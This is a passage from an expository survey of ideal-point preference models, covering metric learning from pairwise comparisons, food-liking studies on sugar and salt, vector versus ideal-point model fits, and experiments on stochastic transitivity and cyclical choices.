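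Van Deun and colleagues repeated the exercise with six restricted models on six data sets, producing 36 maps for each way of running the program. When they treated ranks as equally spaced numbers and used the computed start, they could interpret all 36. When they used only the order of the ranks, they could interpret 19, or 10 if they instead kept the solution with the lowest loss out of 51 starts. They judged interpretability themselves, and six data sets is a small sample. Still, the comparison suggests that the equal spacing accounted for much of the interpretability. Equal spacing is a strong assumption, because it implies that a person prefers their first choice to their second by as much as they prefer their ninth to their tenth.

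The ideal-point model with its points kept near the centre did best. From the computed start, it gave a readable map for all six data sets, even when the program used only the order of the preferences. No pure vector map was readable under that condition.

### Learning the distance from comparisons

More recent work in machine learning returns to the external route, but with comparisons in place of ratings. It takes the positions of the items as known, for example from embeddings, so the items can't collapse into a ring. The unknowns are each person's ideal point a and the matrix M that defines the distance. If d is the number of coordinates, the difference between the squared distances from a to items x and y is

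$$x^{\top}Mx-y^{\top}My+(x-y)^{\top}v,\qquad v=-2Ma$$

This is linear in M and v, so each comparison would supply one linear equation if a person could report the difference exactly. If M has an inverse, a can then be computed from M and v. M contains d(d+1)/2 separate numbers and v contains d, so each person has d(d+1)/2 + d unknowns, as in the full quadratic model, and has to answer at least that many questions. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that is about 8.4 million questions.

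Xu and Davenport devised the first method for estimating both the distance metric M and the ideal point a from one person's choices. In simulations with 100 items and up to ten coordinates, the errors fell rapidly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. When the true distance was not Euclidean, their method estimated the ideal point more accurately than two methods that assumed it was. They did not prove how many comparisons the method needs.

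*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives such results for many people at once. It assumes that people may have different ideal points but all measure distance with the same M. K people share the d(d+1)/2 unknowns in M, and each person adds only d more. The minimum number of comparisons is therefore d(d+1)/2 + dK in total, or d + d(d+1)/(2K) per person on average, and each person must answer at least d. With ten coordinates, one person alone needs at least 65 comparisons, while 100 people together need an average of about 10.6 each. If the number of people grows at least in proportion to d, the number of comparisons per person grows like d instead of d².

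That minimum assumes exact reports of the differences. Canal and colleagues prove that it is then also sufficient, with probability one, if the items come from a continuous distribution and the researcher chooses the pairs carefully. Roughly, d of each person's comparisons must be independent, and each remaining comparison, used to learn M, must include a new item. However many people take part, the study needs at least d(d+1)/2 + d + 1 items, which is 66 for ten coordinates and more than eight million for 4,096.

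Real people only say which item they prefer, and sometimes make mistakes. For such answers, Canal and colleagues bound the error in predicting choices among the same items. They assume that the researcher draws people and pairs at random, that the items lie within one unit of the origin, that M, v and the differences in squared distance are bounded, and that the loss is convex with a limited slope, as the Bradley-Terry loss is. The number of answers per person is again of order d + d²/K. The theorem guarantees predictions nearly as good as those of the best ideal-point model within the bounds, even if the ideal-point model is false, but that best model could still predict poorly.

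If the distance depends on only r combinations of the coordinates, the number of answers needed per person falls from order d to order r. The proof assumes that items and ideal points are normally distributed and that the number of people is at least of order d².

Canal and colleagues need stronger assumptions to recover M and v than to predict choices. They assume that people choose according to a shared M, that the researcher knows the link function, and that there are at least the minimum number of items. Under these assumptions, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of random comparisons grows. But the error bound contains a constant that depends on how the items are spread out. Canal and colleagues leave open how this constant changes with d and the number of items, so a researcher can't use the theorem to work out how many answers to collect.

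The assumption that everyone shares one distance can be tested. Canal and colleagues used data from 48 people who compared 37 colours, each described by lightness and two other coordinates. A shared M learned from these comparisons predicted new choices much better than Euclidean distance did. A separate M for each person did better still after many questions, but slightly worse than the shared M when each person had answered fewer than 20. With three coordinates, each person has only nine unknowns, so fitting a separate M needs unusually few answers here. Still, the result suggests that these people didn't all weigh the coordinates the same way.

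### When each person answers fewer than d questions

Asking each person even d questions is impractical if d is in the thousands. Yet *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that d or fewer answers per person generally provide no information about M, even with infinitely many people, because for any other valid M, one can choose new ideal points that reproduce every answer. The theorem assumes exact answers and items in general position, which means that any d lines joining pairs of items point in independent directions unless some of them form a closed loop. Almost every finite set of items is in general position.

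The case d = 1 shows why. M is now a single weight on length, which is again measured in hundreds of words. Suppose somebody reports that a 300-word answer beats a 100-word one by 4 units of squared distance. A weight of 1 and an ideal of 300 words would explain this, but so would a weight of 4 and an ideal of 225 words. Asking another person one question doesn't help, because it adds one equation and one unknown ideal. Asking the same person a second question can distinguish the two explanations. If they compare 300 words with 400, the shorter answer wins by 1 if the weight is 1 and by 10 if it is 4.

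Wang and colleagues also show how to learn M when many items fall into families, each confined to a subspace with only r dimensions. Within a family, a person chooses as if their ideal point were in that subspace, even if it isn't. If the items in the family are varied enough and the answers are exact, r(r+1)/2 people can reveal the distance within it by answering r + 1 suitable questions each. Different people can judge different families, and the researcher then combines the results into M. This works only if the families together cover enough directions. If each family is a line, there must be at least d(d+1)/2 of them, or 55 for ten coordinates.

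Wang and colleagues prove that M can be approximately recovered from noisy choices if the estimate for each family is already close. Their simulations used ten coordinates and 80 lines, and recovered M fairly well from as few as two noisy choices per person when enough people judged each line. Recovery can break down as the items stray from the lines. All of these tests used synthetic data, so they don't show whether embeddings of real items have the required structure. The method recovers only the shared distance, and locating one person's ideal point still takes on the order of d answers even when M is known.

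## Evidence from food and product studies

Simulated choices can show that a method recovers ideal points, but not that people have them. A simple test is to vary the amount of one ingredient, ask people how much they like each version, and see whether their liking peaks before the strongest version.

### Liking and sweetness

Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, gave 148 students and staff at the University of Sussex plain water and seven sugar solutions, the strongest with 342 grams of sucrose per litre. Participants sipped each sample, spat it out and rated it from −50 to +50, then repeated the series. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar ratings, produced three large groups and several tiny ones, which the researchers merged into the large ones. They also dropped two people with erratic ratings. Of the remaining 146, 46 (31.5%)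 liked the solutions more as they got sweeter, 27 (18.5%) liked them less, and 73 (50%) liked a moderate amount of sugar best, typically about 86 grams per litre.

All three groups noticed the solutions getting sweeter, so the people whose liking peaked and then fell were not failing to taste the extra sugar. But their peak was low. In the main cluster of 70 people, average liking was 1 for the weakest sugar solution, 8.9 at the peak and −1.5 for the strongest, a range of about ten points on a 100-point scale.

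Preferences also varied within each group. Of the 46 likers, 22 gave their highest rating to a solution weaker than the strongest. These 22 rated the second-strongest solution 30.6 on average and the strongest 25.3, which suggests that some likers also have a turning point, near the top of the range. Nine people in the peaked group rated the strongest solution highest. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each person tasted each solution only twice.

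Many studies sort people only into likers and dislikers, with no category for people whose liking peaks at an intermediate concentration. Iatridi and colleagues applied two common rules for this sorting to their own data, which included 73 such people. One rule counts people as likers only if they rate the strongest solution highest, and it classified 64 of the 73 as dislikers. The other counts people as likers if they give a positive rating to a solution of 171 grams per litre, and it classified 58 of the 73 as likers.

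Other samples show similar patterns in different proportions. *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* reports the same three groups among 126 Americans. Among the 1,138 people in *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability*, liking kept rising with sugar for 39% and levelled off for 41%. For the other 21%, it peaked between 83 and 119 grams per kilogram and then fell. *Patterns of Sweet Taste Liking*, a pilot study with 26 adults, tested solutions of up to about 460 grams per litre. Half of the participants liked fairly weak solutions best, and the other half greatly liked the strong ones.

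The range of sweetness tested explains some of these differences. Iatridi and colleagues mention a study by Garneau and others in which liking fell with sweetness for only 55 of 650 adults. The strongest solution in that study had about 137 grams per litre, not far above the level where liking usually peaks, so people who dislike very sweet drinks had little chance to show it.

### Salt, acid and chilli

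Endrizzi, Cliceri and colleagues (2021), in *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models*, tested foods on 2,258 Italians. They made four versions of each food with different amounts of one ingredient and asked people to rate their liking from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Average liking for chocolate pudding rose from 42.0 to 64.5 as they added sugar. Liking for pear juice fell from 66.8 to 47.7 with more citric acid, and liking for tomato juice fell from 58.4 to 48.3 with more capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot. Only salt produced a peak at an intermediate level, with average liking of 60.8 for the second-least salty bean purée and 39.3 for the saltiest.

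The peak for salt doesn't come from mixing people with opposite tastes. *Patterns of sensory and hedonic responses for salty and umami tastes* divides 2,878 people who tasted bean purée into two clusters. The larger cluster (64%) liked the second version best, and the smaller one liked the second and third versions best.

For salt in water, by contrast, *The Effects of Acute Sleep Curtailment on Salt Taste Measures* found that liking fell as the solutions got saltier, both among people who liked all of them and among people who disliked all of them. Hardly anyone drinks salt water, so this is weak evidence of how much salt people want in soup. The evidence on fat is more limited. Endrizzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which women's liking fell more steeply than men's as mixtures of milk and sugar tasted fattier.

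### Average curves and individual curves

Average ratings can peak where no individual's ratings do, and they can also hide peaks that most individuals' ratings have. The table shows invented ratings, out of 9, for lemonades with three amounts of sugar.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1:** first person | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Second person | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of both | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
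| **Group 2:** three people, each | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Fourth person | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Average of all four | 4 | 5.75 | 6 |

In group 1, the medium lemonade has the highest average liking, although it is neither person's favourite. This happens because each person's liking changes little between medium and their favourite but drops sharply on the other side of medium. If both curves were straight lines, the average would be a straight line too. In group 2, three of the four people like the medium lemonade best, but the average keeps rising because the fourth person cares much more about sugar than the others.

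Averages can hide opposing preferences in real data too. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* groups 100 people by how much they liked the strongest of five sweet solutions, giving 28 sweet-likers and 72 "dislikers". The likers' average rating rises from −8 for the weakest solution to 51 for the strongest. The dislikers' average starts at 8, peaks at 15 for the middle solution and falls to −16. Across all 100 people, the average peaks at 14 for the middle solution and falls to 2.5 for the strongest. Someone who saw only this overall average would conclude that people are indifferent to very sweet water, when one group likes it and the other dislikes it.

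The location of the average peak also depends on the share of participants from each group, even if no one's taste changes. With equal numbers from the two groups, the peak would move to the second-strongest solution, which has twice as much sugar. If likers made up more than about 54% of the sample, the average would keep rising up to the strongest solution.

The chocolate pudding results resemble group 2. Endrizzi and colleagues sorted people by the correlation between how sweet they found the four puddings and how much they liked them. In the largest cluster (62% of people), liking rose strongly with sweetness. In each of the other three clusters (847 people in total), liking peaked, but these peaks disappeared in the overall average. Correlation is a poor way to find peaks, however, because a perfectly symmetrical peak gives a correlation of zero, the same as no preference at all.

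This also happens with images. Psychologists commonly report that people's liking for images rises with complexity up to a moderate level, then falls. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) asked 30 people to rate computer-generated grey images. They found that this curve came from combining people with different curves, including a group whose liking fell steadily as the images became more complex.

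### Estimating an ideal on several attributes

Coombs assumed that people judge an item by comparing it with an ideal they imagine. In *A general recognition theory model for identifying an ideal stimulus*, Inglis, Bird and Ashby (2022) turned this idea into a model that estimates that ideal on every attribute people rate. They showed 29 students 20 computer-generated planets. The students rated each planet from 1 to 7 for water, clouds, rings, moons, blue-green colour and red-yellow colour. In separate rounds, the students rated how important it was to send a photograph of the planet back to Earth, and the researchers used this rating as the measure of liking.

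In this model, a person's impression of a planet and the ideal they imagine both vary randomly from one viewing to the next. Liking depends on the Mahalanobis distance between the two, which gives more weight to attributes whose ideal varies less. If people imagine nearly the same amount of cloud every time, the model treats clouds as important to them and penalises departures heavily. The estimated variance was 23 for clouds, 34 for water and 559 for moons, so a planet's moons hardly affected its rating.

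The model accounted for 96% of the variance in the attribute ratings and 74% of the variance in the importance ratings. Inglis and colleagues consider the second figure impressive, since the students may also have cared about things they didn't rate. But the estimated ideal had more water and more cloud than any planet in the study. These were the two attributes that mattered most, and the students may simply have preferred more of both. If so, a vector model, which Inglis and colleagues did not try, might have fitted just as well. The model also used data on only 20 planets to estimate 27 parameters for the ideal and its variances and covariances. Because it pools all 29 students, some of the apparent variation in what a person imagines may be disagreement between students.

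DeSarbo and colleagues applied their unfolding model to choices between real brands of painkiller. Seven administrative staff at the University of Pennsylvania saw photographs of eight brands, with prices and ingredients, and chose one from each of the 28 possible pairs. The model calculated each brand's position from its price and its amounts of aspirin, acetaminophen (paracetamol), buffering ingredients and caffeine. It reproduced 73% of the 196 choices with one dimension, 85% with two and 87% with three. On the two-dimensional map, one axis mainly separated aspirin from acetaminophen, and the other varied with price and buffering.

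The 85% figure probably overstates how well the two-dimensional version would predict new choices, because DeSarbo and colleagues estimated its 23 parameters from these same choices. The model also got some favourites wrong. One person chose Bufferin and Excedrin in six of the seven pairs each appeared in, and Vanquish in only four, yet the model gives Vanquish as that person's most likely purchase. Not all of the participants' reasons require an ideal point, either. One participant was allergic to aspirin and wanted none, which an arrow pointing away from aspirin would describe just as well.

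### Whether the best level of one attribute depends on another

Someone who likes a lot of sugar in sour lemonade may want much less in mild lemonade. To detect such an interaction, a researcher has to vary both attributes independently. Changing a single ingredient can mislead, because it often affects several attributes. In Endrizzi and colleagues' chocolate pudding, the added sugar raised average perceived sweetness from 6.3 to 34.2 on a 100-point scale and lowered bitterness from 30.9 to 6.9. People may have liked the sugary puddings partly because they were less bitter.

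Whether there is an interaction can also depend on how one measures the attribute. Endrizzi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moskowitz and others added five amounts of sucrose to vanilla pudding, yellow cake, a cherry drink and water. No single concentration was best for all four, but people liked each best at about the same perceived sweetness. A model based on grams of sugar would therefore need a different ideal for each food, while a model based on perceived sweetness could use one ideal for all of them.

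The green bean experiment varied salt and sugar independently, with four levels of each, giving 16 samples, and 25 tasters judged each pair of samples in each order. Cooper and Nakanishi estimated the best levels at 3.2 for salt and 2.1 for sugar, both inside the tested range of 1 to 4. Their model has no interaction term, so it assumes that the best salt level is the same at every sugar level, but it allows the best levels to depend on tasting order. The estimates for salt were 3.05 in one order and 3.78 in the other, and those for sugar were 2.19 and 1.94.

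The planet data give a more direct sign of interaction. The amounts of water and cloud in the imagined ideal correlate at about −0.73. In the fitted model, the best amount of water falls by about 0.9 units for each additional unit of cloud, if the other attributes can also adjust. Inglis and colleagues point out that clouds cover the surface and leave less water visible. The students may therefore have been imagining planets that could exist rather than expressing a preference for less water under heavy cloud.

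*Social groups and polarization of aesthetic values from symmetry and complexity* maps individual people's ratings of images that vary in symmetry and complexity. The researchers expected people to like high symmetry and medium complexity best if the two attributes affected liking independently. Only two of the eight people whose maps they show as examples did. But this could happen without any interaction if the other six had different ideal levels of symmetry or complexity. Overall, these studies give much stronger evidence that attributes have ideal levels than that attributes interact.

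### Vector and ideal-point models on the same data

An ideal-point model may not predict people's choices better than a vector model, even if many of them have a turning point. Cooper and Nakanishi designed their logit test to distinguish the two models, and it favoured the vector model for pay packages and the ideal-point model for green beans.

Johnson (1998), in *Product Mapping with Perceptions and Preferences*, compared the two on artificial data and on real data about motorcycles. In the artificial data, 300 simulated commuters judged eight buses that differed in colour, speed and roominess. Their ideal speed and roominess varied widely around a moderate average, and they ignored colour. For the real data, 150 American motorcyclists rated the five brands they knew best on the five attributes they considered most important. They then divided 100 points between the brands in each of eight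 pairs, according to how likely they were to buy each one.

| Data | Measure of fit | Vector | Ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay packages (Cooper and Nakanishi) | variance explained | 83% | 88% |
| Green beans (Cooper and Nakanishi) | variance explained | 24% | 40% |
| Simulated buses (Johnson) | pairs in the right order | 80% | 92% |
| Motorcycles (Johnson) | pairs in the right order | 93% | 92% |

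The ideal-point model does clearly better for the beans, where the best level lies inside the tested range. It also does better for the buses, where many of the simulated ideals lie near the middle of the range, although many others lie outside it. The advantage for the beans remains after a correction for the model's extra parameters, with figures of 23% and 38%.

The motorcycle attributes included quality, safety and service, which few riders would want less of. Another attribute, "has the image I prefer", already contains the rider's ideal. Similarly, loudness would need an ideal point because riders may disagree about how loud a motorcycle should be, but an attribute worded "sounds the way I like" would not need one. Cooper and Nakanishi credit Coombs and Davison with the general point that the same preferences may fit a vector model with one set of attributes and an ideal-point model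 with another.

The motorcycle data were also a weak test. Each rider compared only five brands, which can be ranked in 120 ways. On a flat map with five brands, a suitable arrow can produce 20 of these rankings and a suitable ideal point can produce 46, so either model can fit many different sets of choices. Johnson's ideal-point model was less flexible, because it required each ideal to lie among the brands the rider had rated. A difference of one percentage point is therefore weak evidence for either model.

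For the simulated buses, choosing the right attributes mattered as much as choosing the right model. Johnson also drew a two-dimensional map based only on how different the buses looked, and one of its dimensions represented colour. With that map, the ideal-point model predicted 79% of the pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the vector model did with a map of speed and roominess.

All the percentages in the table measure how well a model reproduces the data used to fit it. Predicting choices held back from the fitting is a more informative test, because extra parameters then help only if they capture something real. According to Cooper and Nakanishi, Davison found that earlier unfolding models seldom predicted significantly better than vector models, even when they did better in tests of this kind.

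In Cattin and Punj's simulations of conjoint analysis, the linear model performed better when data were scarce and noisy, but the simulations included only monotone preferences. In the colour study by Canal and colleagues, ideal-point models predicted new choices made by real people, but they were compared only with each other. Neither study measured how much a part-worth or ideal-point model improves predictions for an attribute that people want in moderation.

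### Why a vector model can fit a peaked preference

A straight line can fit a person's liking scores well even when their ideal lies inside the tested range. Suppose someone tastes five lemonades with sugar levels 1 to 5, and their liking falls with the squared distance from their ideal level. Without noise, the share of the variance that a straight line explains depends on where the ideal is.

| Ideal sugar level | Variance explained by a straight line |
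|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 96% |

If a person's ideal sugar level is 4, the line fits fairly well but wrongly predicts that they would prefer level 5, which they like no better than level 3. It also predicts that they would like a lemonade at level 10 even more. A model can therefore predict choices among existing products quite well and still be useless for deciding how much sugar to put in a new one.

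Noise makes the turning point harder to see. The ratings of Sussex participants with a peak varied by only about ten points over a 32-fold range of sugar concentrations, so a few careless ratings could hide one person's peak. When people rate only a handful of products, the extra parameters of an ideal-point model may fit errors instead of preferences.

The fit is often inconclusive, so it helps to consider how people make their judgments. Ennis and Ennis (2013), in *Mapping Hedonic Data*, argue that researchers should consider the process that produced their liking data to interpret the results correctly. People plausibly compare a soup's saltiness with the saltiness they want, but an employee is much less likely to compare a pay rise with an ideal amount and reject one that is too big. Cooper and Nakanishi reason similarly that any ideal amount of extra salary must lie far beyond what the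 packages offered.

### Just-about-right scales and stated ideals

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a product has too much or too little of something. On a *just-about-right scale*, a taster rates a lemonade as much too sweet, too sweet, just about right, not sweet enough or not nearly sweet enough. Each answer compares the lemonade with the taster's own ideal, so researchers need only one product to learn whether that ideal is sweeter or less sweet.

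The scale assumes that there is a right amount. Someone who always wants more sugar will answer "not sweet enough" to every lemonade, and a researcher who tests only one lemonade can't distinguish this person from someone whose ideal is slightly sweeter than that lemonade. The answers also don't show how much to change the recipe, since "too sweet" could mean 10 grams of sugar per litre too much or 50.

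Researchers often combine these answers with liking ratings in a *penalty analysis*. Suppose 60 of 100 tasters say the sweetness is about right and give the lemonade 7.2 out of 9 on average, while 30 say it is too sweet and give it 5.8. The penalty for being too sweet is 1.4 points. A less sweet lemonade might not gain 1.4 points among those 30 people, though. Some of them may dislike the aftertaste and blame the sugar, and others may call it too sweet because they think they should eat less sugar. A less sweet version could also disappoint the 60 who were satisfied. To find out, the developer has to make it and have people taste it.

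Describing a complete ideal product is harder than saying that a lemonade is too sweet. *Construction of an Ideal Map (IdMap) based on the ideal profiles* compares the ideals that consumers describe with a preference map based on their liking ratings. For perfumes, the best product for the largest number of people lay within the range tested, and the two methods agreed. For croissants, it lay outside that range. The consumers may have wanted a croissant unlike any they tasted, or they may have exaggerated when describing their ideal. Finding out would require baking such a croissant and having them taste it.

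People seem likely to exaggerate their ideal for attributes they always want more of. The motorcyclists also rated their ideal motorcycle, and Johnson sorted their answers into three clusters. In two clusters, which together held 64% of the riders, the average ideal lay far beyond every real brand. Johnson questions whether such ratings make sense when the best level might be infinite. A rider who gives the ideal motorcycle the highest rating for quality has reached the end of the scale without identifying a level above which more quality would be worse.

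People seem able to report their tastes in broad terms. In Endrizzi and colleagues' study, participants whose liking for the pudding rose strongly with sweetness reported liking milk chocolate and sweetened coffee more, and dark chocolate less, than other participants did. But these foods were familiar, and it is much easier to say whether one likes sweetened coffee than to say how much sugar it should contain.

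Ratings of real samples also have limits, because one or two ratings near the peak of liking reveal little about where a particular person's ideal lies. When Iatridi and colleagues compared two rounds of tasting, agreement was moderate to good for every solution except the one with 43 grams of sugar per litre, one step below the usual peak. The reason may be partly statistical, since this measure of agreement is low when people differ little, and all three groups liked that solution about equally.

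## Choice frequencies that a single score cannot reproduce

People who compare the same two items twice don't always make the same choice. The Bradley-Terry model treats this as noise and assumes that how often it happens depends only on the gap between the items' fixed scores. But people also choose differently because what they want changes from day to day. A changing ideal can produce choice frequencies that no single score reproduces, even if the person never makes a mistake.

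### An ideal length that varies

Suppose a person always picks whichever answer is closer to their ideal length, and that this ideal depends on how much of a hurry they are in. Over many occasions it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Answer A has 150 words, B has 260 and C has 280, which puts them at −1, 1.2 and 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. The person picks the shorter of two answers whenever their ideal falls below the midpoint between them. If x and y are the two lengths in standard deviations from the mean, with x the shorter, then

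$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The midpoint between A and B is 205 words, so the person picks A over B 54% of the time. They pick B over C 92% of the time and A over C 62% of the time.

On each occasion, the person's preferences form a consistent ranking. They rank the answers A, B, C when their ideal length is below 205 words (54% of the time); B, A, C when it is between 205 and 215 (8%); B, C, A when it is between 215 and 270 (30%); and C, B, A when it is above 270 (8%).

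A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two pairs puts A 0.16 above B and B 2.43 above C. A is then 2.59 above C, which predicts that the person picks A over C 93% of the time instead of 62%. The prediction is wrong because the model can only explain the 92% preference for B over C by a large gap in score, even though the two answers are nearly the same. Both are usually too long and C is almost always slightly worse, but the difference between them matters little when either is compared with A.

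Changing the link function would not help, because any model in which the choice probability rises with the difference between two fixed scores implies *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if a person usually picks A over B and B over C, they pick A over C at least as often as they make the more frequent of those two choices, here 92% of the time. A fourth answer of 140 words shows the problem more clearly. The person picks it over the 260-word answer exactly half the time, so the two must have the same score. Equal scores would make the person equally likely to pick either one over the 280-word answer, but they pick the 260-word answer over it 92% of the time and the 140-word answer only 58% of the time.

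### Coombs's laterality effect

The 140-word and 260-word answers are both 60 words from the average ideal, and the 280-word answer is 80 words from it. The 280-word answer is on the same side of the ideal as the 260-word answer and on the opposite side from the 140-word answer. Coombs's theory predicts that people judge pairs on opposite sides less consistently, which psychologists call a *laterality effect*. If the ideal rises by 10 words, the 260-word and 280-word answers both get closer to it, and their order changes only if the ideal passes 270 words. The same rise brings the 280-word answer closer and takes the 140-word answer farther away.

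Coombs used shades of grey to study inconsistent choices during a year at the University of Amsterdam in 1955–56, and published the work in 1958. People chose between greys, and each person could have their own ideal grey, with some shades too light and others too dark. Tversky (1992), a former student of Coombs, credits the experiment in the memoir *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* with showing that a theory of sensation has to include ideal points.

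Later tests also measured response times. In *Latency, stochastic dominance, and laterality effects*, Petrusic (1966) defined a version of transitivity for how quickly people choose and found that it matched the transitivity of their choice frequencies. Laterality affected both, as Coombs's theory predicts. The response times are useful support for the theory because researchers measure them separately from the choices.

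A fixed ideal point with a Bradley-Terry choice rule would not explain the effect, because utility would then be an ordinary scalar and the 140-word and 260-word answers would do equally well against any third answer. The effect depends on whether the randomness comes from the ideal point or from the choice rule.

### The wandering ideal point model

Carroll and De Soete describe a model by De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo that extends the example to several attributes. In the *wandering ideal point model*, a person draws a new ideal point a from a normal distribution each time they choose, and picks the item closer to it. Let μ be the average ideal, and suppose that a varies by the same amount σ in every direction. The difference between two squared distances is linear in a, so it is also normally distributed, and

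$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2-\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma\,\lVert x-y\rVert}\right)$$

The numerator is a difference in utility, as in a model with one fixed ideal. The denominator grows with the distance between the two items, so a given difference in utility produces more consistent choices between similar items than between dissimilar ones. The fraction is the distance from μ to the line halfway between the items, in units of σ. If the ideal varies more in some directions than in others, a covariance matrix replaces σ.

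This model implies *moderate stochastic transitivity*, which requires only that the person picks A over C at least as often as they pick A over B or B over C, whichever is less frequent. To see why, let u be utility, d the distance between items, and t the smaller of [u(A) − u(B)]/d(A, B) and [u(B) − u(C)]/d(B, C). Adding the two utility differences gives u(A) − u(C) ≥ t[d(A, B) + d(B, C)]. The distance from A to C through B is at least the direct distance, so u(A) − u(C) ≥ t · d(A, C).

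The table applies each condition to the example, where the person picks A over B 54% of the time and B over C 92% of the time. The person actually picks A over C 62% of the time.

| Condition | Required frequency of A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least 54% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 92% |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 93% |

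Carroll and De Soete consider the moderate condition the realistic one. They imagine someone who can't decide between a holiday in Hawaii and one in Acapulco, but who would always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Hawaii alone. Under strong transitivity, that person would also always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco, which is absurd. The weak condition is too permissive because it allows someone to pick A over B and B over C 99% of the time but A over C only 51% of the time.

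Strong transitivity can fail even when the items differ in only one attribute, as the three answers above differ only in length. This can happen if the person wants a moderate amount of the attribute and that amount varies. Carroll and De Soete also say that strong transitivity can hardly fail unless the items differ in more than one dimension, which is true of attributes like money.

### Cycles without inconsistent preferences

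In the wandering ideal point model, a person usually picks whichever item is closer to their average ideal, so their majority choices always rank the items in a single order. A *cycle*, in which the person usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, would violate even weak stochastic transitivity. No model that gives each item one score and has the person usually pick the higher-scoring item could reproduce such a cycle.

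Choice frequencies can form a cycle even when nobody has cyclical preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who regularly offers an adviser a choice of two places to meet. Out of 30 offers for each pair, the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The adviser teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and picks whichever place is closer to that day's classroom. Her ideal point moves between three locations. Majority votes among several people can cycle for the same reason.

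If a person has a transitive ranking on every occasion, their frequencies do have to satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

$$P(A \succ B)+P(B \succ C)-P(A \succ C)\le 1$$

Suppose another adviser picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If these choices came from a mixture of transitive rankings, the adviser would have to prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. No such mixture can explain the choices if the adviser picks A over C only 70% of the time. Yet this adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, while the one who moves between classrooms violates it.

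### Experiments on cycles in one person's choices

The best-known claim that individuals have cyclical preferences comes from an experiment published in 1969 by Amos Tversky, Coombs's former student. He used five gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. In the 2007 dollars of a later replication, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Somebody who ignores small differences in probability will pick the larger prize when two gambles are neighbours in this series, but may prefer the better chance when comparing the first and last, because that difference is hard to ignore. Tversky selected eight people from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, and each judged all ten pairs 20 times. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it most of the time, and concluded that some of the eight participants had intransitive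 preferences.

Statisticians have disputed this ever since. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of the violations was significant under the correct test. In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models by Bayesian methods and supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the triangle inequality. Six of the eight people's choice frequencies violated it, but only one person's did so by more than chance could easily explain.

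Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged three sets of gambles, making 20 choices for every pair. Two of the 54 tests showed a significant violation of transitivity, both from the same student, and two or three would be expected by chance alone. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen alternatives to transitive preferences, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

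In one of the three sets, every gamble had the same expected value, so only the risk differed. Coombs thought people have an ideal level of risk and choose gambles to reach it. If he was right and the ideal drifts during the experiment, choices would vary without any ranking being cyclical, which fits these results.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles. In one set, the three equally likely prizes are £15, £15 and £3 for X and £27, £5 and £5 for Z, while Y always pays £10. If the lotteries are independent, X beats Y two thirds of the time, Y beats Z two thirds of the time and Z beats X five ninths of the time. Someone who chooses the lottery more likely to pay more in each pair would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

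Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 people 11 sets of three lotteries, twice. On the set above, 59% of people made cyclical choices the first time and 60% the second, and 26% repeated the same cycle. The rate for the other sets was between 4% and 35%. Butler and Pogrebna calculate that random draws from transitive rankings can produce cycles in one direction at most 29.6% of the time. Counting both directions raises the limit to a third, which is still far below 60%. The most common cycle ran in the opposite direction to the one predicted by the rule of picking the option most likely to win, so the experiment is stronger evidence that cycles occur than that this rule explains them.

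*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) used the same design to find out whether a few people cycle consistently or many people do so occasionally. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum assumes that someone who answers the same question differently within a session has made a mistake, while a change between sessions can reflect a real change of preference. For example, if 18% of the repeated pairs disagree, the error rate is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Seven people showed significant evidence of cyclical preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed.

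Birnbaum also objects to the triangle inequality as a test. A person with one fixed ranking who makes mistakes 10%, 10% and 30% of the time on the three choices would produce frequencies of 90%, 90% and 70%, the same as the supposedly irrational second adviser. The test can also miss real cycles. A person whose preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle another third, and a transitive ranking the rest of the time would satisfy the inequality.

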